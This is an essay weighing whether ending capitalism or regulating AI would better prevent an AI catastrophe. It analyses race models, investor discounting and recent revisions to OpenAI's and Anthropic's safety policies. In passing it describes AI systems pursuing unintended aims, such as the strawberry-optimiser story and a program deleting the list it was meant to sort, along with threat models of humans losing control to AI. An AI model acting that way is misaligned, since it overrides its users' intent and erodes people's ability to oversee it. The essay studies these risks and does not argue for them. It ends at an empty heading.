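# Ending capitalism or regulating AI: which would do more to prevent an AI catastrophe

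## What counts as capitalism, as an AI catastrophe and as a remedy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the mental work that people do. Many of the researchers who build them think that more capable versions could kill enormous numbers of people or take control of the future away from humans. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of computer scientists in which about two thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 38 percent thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

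People who take the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously disagree about where it comes from. Some blame capitalism, because private companies build most of the leading systems and competition between them rewards speed over care. They think AI laws would leave this cause in place, and that only a different economic system would remove the danger. Others think governments can reduce the danger with safety rules, liability and limits on computing power, whoever owns the companies. The two sides often misunderstand each other, mostly because "capitalism" and "catastrophe" can each mean several things.

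### Capitalism comes in degrees

In *Capitalism and the very long term*, the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh (2025) calls an economy capitalist if it meets two conditions. Private owners, or people acting for them, make most of the decisions about production because they own the property, and they make those decisions under the incentives and constraints of market competition. A command economy meets neither condition, since officials decide by political authority and face no market rivals. An economy of worker cooperatives meets only the second, since the firms compete for customers but people get their say by working there. If competition is what makes AI dangerous, cooperatives that competed to build it would be dangerous too.

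No real economy is entirely capitalist. States run schools, build roads and forbid some products, and volunteers write encyclopedias. The useful question about a country is therefore how capitalist it is. Weak anticapitalism means making the economy less capitalist than it is now, while strong anticapitalism means replacing capitalism as the main way of organising production. Venkatesh, whose argument starts from the market's neglect of people not yet born, defends the weak version with some confidence and the strong one more tentatively.

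Under these definitions, a law that forbids a company to release an untested AI model already counts as a mild form of weak anticapitalism, because it takes a production decision away from the owners. The dispute is therefore about whether anything short of strong anticapitalism would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Four routes to a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. This is broader than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord limits to threats to "humanity's long-term potential" (quoted in *The Economics of p(doom)*, 2025). A pandemic that killed a billion people but left the rest to recover would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Layoffs, biased software and higher electricity bills are also harms, and capitalism may well be to blame for some of them,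 but they count here only if they lead to a catastrophe.

The route to catastrophe that gets the most attention is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, retells Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, redesigns itself to do the job better, and concludes that it should destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Nobody has to build in malice for this to happen. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, mentions a small, real case in which a program meant to remove the sorting errors in a list deleted the list. Profit could plausibly make misalignment worse. A company that spends another six months on tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which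 gives rivals a reason to cut safety work to be first. People in the field call this racing. Companies can also expect more revenue from systems that act on their own than from systems that wait for permission.

Misuse requires only an obedient AI system and a user who wants to do harm, so it can happen without misalignment. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that making a bioweapon involves steps that no textbook or search engine supplies. Amodei said AI tools could already fill in some of these steps and might fill in all of them within two or three years. A terrorist using such tools would not be after money, but the seller would be, and it earns more by offering a capable model to everyone than by turning away questionable customers.

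Another route to an AI catastrophe is war, or an accident that leads to one. Suppose that two nuclear powers each let AI systems judge whether an attack is under way, because the other side's systems are faster than any general, and one system mistakes a rocket launch for a missile. Governments have already started handing over smaller decisions. Lovely cites a New Scientist report from October 2023 that Ukraine had made the first battlefield use of lethal autonomous weapons, and notes that Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed new international law on them. Arms makers profit from such weapons, but profit explains little of this route because the demand comes from states that are afraid of each other.

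The last route is slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Wages make up around 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending around 70 percent. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that let the AI decide, so oversight shrinks. Wages shrink too, and with them the power of ordinary buyers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour has little reason to keep those citizens represented. All this can happen without any AI system rebelling. Market pressure drives most of the early steps, so the case against profit is strongest for this route, although the paper describes similar pressures inside states and culture.

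Nobody has measured how much the profit motive contributes to each route to catastrophe. Judging by the mechanisms, it looks like a major driver of slow disempowerment, a serious one of misalignment, a partial one of misuse and a minor one of war. How much anyone can expect to gain by removing it therefore depends on which route worries them most.

### Where the claim comes from

Marx wrote in *Capital* that it took workers time to learn to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital", and so to stop smashing the machines. A blog post, *The problem is not AI* (2026), applies this passage to language models.

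Chiang's essay, which BuzzFeed News published in December 2017, gave the AI version its best-known form. Chiang doubts that the strawberry AI is a real threat. He says technologists find it believable because it behaves like the companies they know, growing exponentially, ignoring side effects and destroying its rivals until it has a monopoly. On this reading, the fear of AI is a disguised fear of capitalism. Chiang does not say that capitalism will cause an AI catastrophe.

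In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agreed that firms resemble hypothetical AIs, since both chase one goal and ignore the rest of what people value. He denied that this resemblance shows such AIs will never exist. Fusion plants resemble stars, but nobody infers from this that fusion power will never arrive. Alexander's logic is right, and it can be taken further. If corporations already show what a single-minded optimiser does under weak oversight, that is a reason to worry more about machines that also pursue a single goal.

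In 2021, Chiang was asked on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast whether to fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", in an extract that kottke.org published as *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. The rest of the extract is almost entirely about jobs. Chiang asks how much anyone would fear a new technology if the whole world were like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. But Denmark is a capitalist country with a large welfare state, which would help a clerk who had lost a job to software but do very little to stop an AI from covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang had been just as moderate in the 2017 essay, asking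 companies "not to abandon capitalism completely" but to rethink how they practise it.

In a 2023 New Yorker essay, excerpted in the blog post *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), Chiang argues that even if somebody builds an AI that offers only socially useful solutions, somebody else can build one that puts shareholder value above everything, and most companies will prefer to buy the second one.

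Unlike Chiang, Lovely takes extinction seriously. In the cover story of the socialist magazine Jacobin's winter 2024 issue, Lovely argues that companies pursuing profit impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the price. One section heading, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", makes a more modest claim than the article's closing phrase, "capitalism versus humanity". Although the rhetoric is anticapitalist, Lovely's demands are mostly for regulation. The article discusses a slowdown, national regulation and international agreements, and Lovely later attacked the California governor's veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in Jacobin.

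O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy whose goal is endless growth will produce AI with the same goal, and they want a "post-growth" economy that aims at wellbeing within environmental limits. Their inference from the economy's goal to the AI's is weak as it stands, because developers do not train models to raise GDP. They could argue more plausibly that commercial pressure shapes what developers train models to do.

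*Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) gives some support to that better version. Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier sort complaints about AI into technical problems and problems with incentives under capitalism. Mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks are technical problems, and developers have worked hard on them. Who benefits, who pays for the energy and who gets paid for the training data are questions about incentives. Flattery is partly both, because it is a technical fault but developers choose to train models that please their users. The essay's main example is an AI assistant for a doctor. The doctor could use the time it saves to listen to patients, or managers could use the same software to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues.

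The distinction is a good one, but neither category includes a catastrophe, and this weakens Sanders and Schneier's case on remedies. They reject a pause in AI research and government screening of the most capable models because, they argue, such proposals treat a social problem as a technical one. They say the goal should not be to slow AI down. They want companies to pay their energy and environmental costs, higher taxes on profits, strong antitrust enforcement and a legal duty to more people than the majority shareholders. Those may all be good ideas, but people propose pauses and screening mainly because of loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, and Sanders and Schneier don't weigh either risk. They also cite China's success with openly released models as proof that pledges to scale back are futile, but that argument is about rivalry between countries and would hold under any economic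 system.

Chiang and Lovely also use the same vocabulary but have opposite worries about competition. In 2017 Chiang worried mainly that Google, Facebook and Amazon had too little of it, which antitrust is the natural way to address, while Lovely worries that AI companies have too much. Breaking up a dominant company might ease Chiang's worry but worsen Lovely's by adding another competitor to the AI race.

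### Three theses that sound like one

Much of the confusion comes from running three claims together:

1. Capitalism worsens the risk of an AI catastrophe.
2. Capitalism is the main cause of that risk.
3. Ending capitalism is the best remedy.

The first thesis requires only that capitalism adds some danger, compared with a similar but less capitalist economy. The second requires that most of the danger would disappear if capitalism did, which is much harder to show because states also play a part in war and misuse. O'Neill and colleagues lean towards the second when they write that the real danger may be the economic system and not AI. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying "that is the capitalist system", though Hinton was talking about unemployment and inequality. The third thesis compares remedies, so it also depends on how likely each remedy is to happen.

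Klein, in a column that Portside reprinted as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, points out that few airplanes crash even though profit-seeking companies operate in that market. An example with invented numbers shows how regulation could prevent more crashes than trying to replace capitalism, even if capitalism is the main cause. Suppose a country without any safety law expects 100 crashes over a decade, 80 of them because private airlines skimp on maintenance to save money. Replacing capitalism would prevent all 80, but it has a 5 percent chance of happening within the decade, so it would prevent 4 crashes on average. Compulsory inspections would prevent only half of the 80, but they have a 50 percent chance of becoming law, so they would prevent 20 on average.

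None of this shows that the third thesis is false. Replacing capitalism would be the better option if its chance of success were above 25 percent, or if the airlines were powerful enough to push the odds of effective inspections below 10 percent. A thoughtful defender of the thesis will rely on the second possibility. Klein reaches a similar conclusion, suggesting that fears about capitalism are really fears about "our inability to regulate capitalism". Aviation also differs from AI in that regulators could learn from each crash, which would be impossible after an extinction.

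Socialists don't agree on the remedy either. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put 50 percent of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and calls for a socialist movement against AI.

### The remedies

Safety rules, liability and limits on computing power are forms of targeted regulation, meaning laws that directly address the dangers of AI without changing ownership. Public ownership changes who owns one industry, so it is a fairly extensive form of weak anticapitalism. Only a new economic system is anticapitalist in the strong sense.

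- **Safety rules, testing and licensing:** the state sets conditions that frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable models, must meet before they train or release one.
- **Liability and insurance:** developers pay for the harm their systems do, which gives them and their insurers a reason to prevent it.
- **Limits on computing power:** governments track or cap the chips and the amount of calculation that go into training and running AI models.
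- **Public ownership:** the state takes a stake in AI companies or takes them over entirely.
- **A new economic system:** something other than private ownership under market competition becomes the main way of organising production.

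## How competition for profit could lead AI developers to take too much risk

The best remedy depends on how private ownership and competition produce the danger. The usual argument is roughly that an AI developer would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, and that it cares less about the distant future than society should. Even if its managers want to be careful, a less careful rival can take their place. As companies replace people with AI, people also lose the bargaining power that made institutions look after them. Some of these steps are much stronger than others, and the strongest has little to do with profit itself.

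### Harm that nobody pays for

Suppose a company worth $500 billion, with a thousand owners, can earn $5 billion by releasing an AI model that has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. (The numbers are invented.) Owners who think only of themselves will count a thousandth of the company's value, which is $500 million, and a thousandth of the value of their own lives. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so the owners' lives add another $10 million. Their total expected loss is about a tenth of what the company would earn, so the release looks well worth it to them. But the same arithmetic for the 340 million people in the United States gives an expected loss of $3.4 trillion, nearly 700 times what the company would earn. That loss is an externality, so it doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

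Venkatesh uses an imaginary case about Alphabet, the company that owns Google, to explain why the people at risk don't pay a company to stop. Alphabet has a technology, perhaps an AI, that does something slightly useful and makes human extinction significantly more likely. Everyone who would rather live has a reason to pay Alphabet to keep it off the market. But each person gets the same protection whether or not they pay, so too few of them pay. People who haven't been born yet have the most to lose, and they can't pay at all. Survival is in this sense a public good, and markets supply too little of such goods. Likewise, if Alphabet had a technology that made extinction less likely, it would have a commercial reason to use it only if it cost less than Alphabet's shareholders would pay for their own extra safety.

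Markets sometimes serve people in the far future. A forester may plant trees that nobody will fell for centuries, because each owner can expect to sell the forest to the next. But Venkatesh argues that investors will always give the last buyer less weight than a present one, because war, expropriation or the collapse of civilisation could break the chain of buyers. The problem is worse when the risk is extinction, because extinction would leave no last buyer.

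*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), estimates how much society should spend to lower a one-time risk of extinction from AI. An American whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. The paper builds a model on this idea, with a baseline extinction risk of 1 percent, realised after ten years. Spending beforehand can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade.

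These assumptions are guesses, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent, mostly those in which the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. These results count only people alive now. If the model also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline figure rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

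The 8.1 percent figure is unreliable because nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars buys. The conclusion that spending on AI safety should rise is harder to dismiss. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", as Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school.

Governments could make up the difference but so far haven't. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the far future. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because markets spend too little on survival, as anticapitalists expect, but so do elected governments with the power to tax. Still, when markets put no price on a risk, a government can add one without changing who owns anything.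 Jones suggests considering a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models, to pay for safety research.

### Impatient investors

Venkatesh also complains that investors discount the future too heavily. Long-term US government debt, one of the safest investments available, has paid an average of 1.7 percent a year above inflation over 30 years. An investor who can get that rate will prefer $20 now to $100 in a century, because the $20 would grow to about $108 by then. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 report on climate change used a rate of 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance that society will not survive to enjoy the benefits. At that rate $20 grows to only $22 in a century, so the $100 is a much better choice. Over a thousand years, $20 grows to more than $400 million at 1.7 percent and to $54 at 0.1 percent.

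Investors have a reason to be less patient than society, because they face every risk that society faces and some others. The end of society would destroy the capital markets, but a revolution could also wipe out investors' assets while leaving everybody alive. Managers may be even less patient, since their own firm can fail when the market thrives, and they may retire before a long project pays off.

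This is largely right, but the contrast with Stern exaggerates the gap. Stern's 0.1 percent applies to people's welfare, while the interest rate applies to money. An extra dollar does less for richer people, so once Stern allowed for economic growth, the rate for money came to about 1.4 percent. Discounting also matters less for AI than for climate change. If the danger comes within ten years, as in Jones's baseline, a rate of 1.7 percent shrinks the loss by only about 15 percent. That rate does erase the value of all the centuries humanity would lose to extinction, but market decisions already left out most of that value.

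### Why a conscientious company may not help

Some people in companies care about more than money, so Venkatesh changes the Alphabet story. This time the executives refuse to release the dangerous technology because they want to protect future generations. But shareholders want a return on their investment, so new capital goes to firms with fewer scruples, and the chief executive loses the job. The successor may be just as decent, but sees that a competitor will probably release something similar anyway, and that Alphabet would fail for nothing if it held back. So Alphabet releases the technology. Venkatesh calls this pressure the "coercive laws of competition", a phrase from Marx.

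A simple model can show whether it would make sense for AI companies to behave this way, but finding out whether they actually do requires evidence.

### A race with no money in it

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

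- n is the number of teams.
- s is the level of safety precautions that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- μ (mu) is the weight of skill. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.

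The team with the highest skill minus safety level, s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose all of them have settled on the same s, and one team thinks about lowering its own precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team, because either AI works with probability s and the payoffs differ by e. So the gain from the cut is ε × se/μ. The cost comes from the 1 in n chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

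se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes complete precautions and s is simply 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take complete precautions and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

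| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is higher when teams know more about their own or each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning if it is careful, so it takes more risk. When every team's skill is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the second team allows.

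In the model, teams keep racing even when they all know that the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With five teams and e = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.04 (a 1 in 5 chance of winning times a 1 in 5 chance that the AI works). If all five took complete precautions, each would expect 0.2, five times as much. But a team that is careful on its own mostly just makes it more likely that a careless rival wins. Teams can therefore join the race without being foolish or suicidal, and real developers who think the risk is small will race even more readily.

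Profit is not one of the model's four quantities. Enmity can come from money, if the winner takes the whole market, but it can equally come from national rivalry, ideology or personal dislike between founders. The model therefore supports the claim that competition is dangerous, but it supports blaming capitalism only to the extent that capitalism increases the number of teams or the enmity between them.

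The model also shows what each remedy would change. A safety rule sets a minimum for s. Liability makes the payoff after a disaster negative for the team that caused it, provided that a court still exists to hear the case and the company is still solvent. Limits on computing power reduce n if only a few developers can get enough chips. A state that merged all the companies in its territory would reduce n to one there. If it instead bought an equal stake in each company, it would lower e, because the state would get paid whichever company won. A new economic system would also lower e, but only the part that comes from money. Nobody can do much about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which neglecting safety gains little.

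The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses once and can't react to the others, and complete precautions always work, which no one can promise about real AI.

### Putting the money back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a newer model to separate the profit motive from other reasons to hurry. In the model, three AI companies are moving from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that beat top human experts at everything. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all.

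According to Gan, each of three racing companies will accept one more month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percent of danger, measured in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks). Of that threshold, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience for money, 0.50 from each company counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If a single rule bound all three companies, the threshold would be 0.25 percent. The racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

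Competition for the prize appears to matter a lot in this model, but its exact share of the extra catastrophe risk is unknown. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then calculated how strong the competition would have to be to make them do so. The result, 7.5, is therefore whatever the other two causes couldn't explain. Competition's share of the extra risk also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. It is 91 percent if competition is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, those shares drop to 69 and 20 percent.

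Here too, the chance of catastrophe rises with more companies, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

A company that slows down alone can still reduce the risk of catastrophe, although Venkatesh's chief executive expected that the company would fail and achieve nothing. If one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down too, from 50 percent of their compute to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, and the careful company probably loses the prize.

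Gan's common rule sets the pace that maximises the three companies' joint payoff, leaving out losses to anyone else. So companies that cared only about money would choose the slow path if they could trust each other to keep to it. Gan finds that they would also choose the slow path if every company published its capability findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some findings back, and foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to build a weapon would read the rest.

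Profit-seeking companies can sometimes slow down without a rule, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A firm that gets ahead of safety exposes both firms to a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is high, racing is not a stable outcome in the main version of the model, and the firms pace themselves. When it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is low, they race.

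Competing firms have reason to slow down when the risk of disaster is large enough. But they lose only their profits in a disaster, so a risk too small to slow them down can still be enormous for everyone else. On Jones's figures, a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify spending a large part of national income to prevent it, but it might well not stop a company competing for a market.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a cheat can build up a lead before the other firm responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge increases the danger instead, because teams move only once and information affects only how desperate they are. Firms that can respond to each other can use information to catch cheats. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's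 model seems more realistic, which supports rules that make companies disclose what they have built.

### Losing control without a disaster

A company racing its competitors might release an AI system that kills people. People could also lose power slowly, without any such release, if institutions stop serving people they no longer need. People can vote, strike or boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed does more to make institutions serve them. They think hardly anyone notices this because institutions have always needed people.

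Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its citizens. A government that lives on oil revenue can do without their taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI could put many governments in that position. Unlike oil, it could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order.

Competition for profit pushes companies to replace workers with AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Companies that employ people must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and payroll contributions, and AI systems come with few equivalent costs. Once a firm expects to automate a job, it has less reason to train anyone to do it, which makes the automation more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots,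 says workers will probably face competition from teams of people and AI assistants before they face AI systems working alone. If those teams win business while the AI distorts their judgments, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though people are still nominally doing it.

A firm that replaces its staff with AI breaks no law and endangers nobody's life, so the unpriced harm here differs from the one in the Alphabet story. The firm slightly reduces how much governments and markets need people. No court could put a figure on that, which makes liability a poor fit for the slow route. Taxes fit it better, since a government could at least stop taxing human work more heavily than machine work.

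But this argument is risky for anticapitalists because it applies to states as well as companies. States that keep people in charge of defence and administration may fall behind states that hand those jobs to AI. It also isn't enough for the state to collect the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments have lost their economic power over the government, while the government has gained economic power over them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

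*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness in the argument, because a slow process gives people many years to interrupt it, and they would still have votes and some bargaining power for much of that time. It is hard to say whether they would use them, since the economy might be booming throughout.

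### Is the problem capitalism or competition?

People who support free markets can also accept most of this argument. The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, thinks markets have made most people in rich countries better off than medieval kings, but also that they are probably leading humanity to build an uncontrollable AI that kills everyone.

Miller builds the argument through a series of externalities, each harder to fix than the last. If a bakery is noisy, the neighbours can complain or accept free bread as compensation. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but the city government can step in, and rich countries have cleaned up most of their air. Global pollution requires a treaty. If the pollution brings benefits now and harm later, politicians will put off acting, and if people disagree about whether it is harmful, politicians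 also have an excuse for the delay. AI has all of these features, and trillions of dollars of profit are at stake. Employees can do little about it either, because an engineer who quits over safety makes only as much difference as the gap in skill between that engineer and the replacement.

Miller suggests reducing competition while keeping private ownership, by letting AI companies collude to slow down. Gan's common rule is roughly what they would agree on. Miller admits that a few companies allowed to collude might become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world.

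People who worry about AI often object to blaming capitalism, because they think any kind of competition would do the same damage. Socialist states could race each other to build AI. Even under a single communist world government, researchers and officials would compete for budgets and prestige, and some would skip safety precautions to get ahead.

The usual reply is that capitalism is not the only version of this process but is the fastest and most efficient. This has some merit. Anyone who can raise the money may enter the race, which raises n. The winner may keep a fortune, which raises e. Investors move their money to whoever is ahead, which punishes caution faster than most government ministries could. Most people would also value a trillion dollars more than prestige.

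But if capitalism is dangerous because it produces many rivals who badly want to win, replacing it helps only if the new system has fewer rivals or rivals who mind losing less, and abolishing private ownership doesn't guarantee either. In a socialist country, five state laboratories competing for one budget would still be five rivals, and planners would still have to worry about how much each laboratory's director minded losing.

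## How AI companies have acted under commercial pressure

If the race models are right, developers will be careful while they are well ahead and cut precautions when a rival gets close. This can be checked at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both publish their safety policies and have rewritten them since the start of 2025. Each company now makes some of its precautions depend on what its rivals do.

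### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for the company's models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, which includes AI that fully automates AI research, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards to require. But it expects to update the framework before any of its models reach that level, and the update could remove the promise.

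The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless company's model would help 1,000 people who want to make a bioweapon. If a second company loosens its safeguards, most of the people it would help can already get help from the first, so it can honestly claim to have added little risk. A third and a fourth company can then claim the same. Once all four have loose safeguards, no company can reduce the risk much by tightening its own alone.

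An actual cut to safeguards is stronger evidence than permission to make one, and The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it now improves models more often, so its tests have to keep up. That is a fair reason to automate tests, but how often to release a model is partly a commercial decision.

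Anthropic originally made a stronger safety commitment than it does now. In 2023 it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, in a passage that PC Gamer quoted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide measures on its own.

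| Subject | Promise in 2025 | Promise since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that could cause a catastrophe | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every close competitor can make a strong case for safety |
| Theft of models by states | Protection required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Protection recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic will do research towards it |
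| AI that can replace an entry-level researcher | A written case that the risks from misaligned aims are acceptable | No separate requirement at this level |
| Help with known biological and chemical weapons | Safeguards against misuse and theft | The same or stronger, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Key materials on testing and release | An overall risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |

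Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They disliked the new policy at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

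Anthropic openly blamed competition. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor quoted an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some of the security it might have needed was, in the words of a RAND report, "currently not possible". These reasons are plausible, but they would also have justified a clearer threshold or a longer pause, and only competition explains why a pause would be a mistake.

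Anthropic's new promise to delay also fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. The company says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and on those rivals not slowing down in response. Rivals do slow down in Gan's model, but nobody knows whether real ones would.

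Anthropic has since softened its position a little. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases its promises don't cover. But days after Anthropic filed to go public, Tom's Hardware reported that the company would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did too.

### Owners with a mission

Both companies set up unusual forms of ownership so that investors would not have the final say. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to fire him were gone. This shows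 that legal control gives a board little power if staff can leave and investors can take their money elsewhere. It doesn't show that investors overruled a safety measure, because the board had complained about Altman's candour and not about a particular safety decision.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may legally weigh a public mission against profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety. The nonprofit therefore kept formal control, but investors now have much more to gain. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes the day-to-day decisions on releases. An internal safety group advises but can't block a release, and the board may reverse the chief executive's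 decision.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses some of the directors and was set up to choose a majority eventually. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. But the board only has to consult the trust before approving changes to the safety policy. The trust was in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and did not prevent the change, though the trustees may have agreed with it.

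### What outsiders can check

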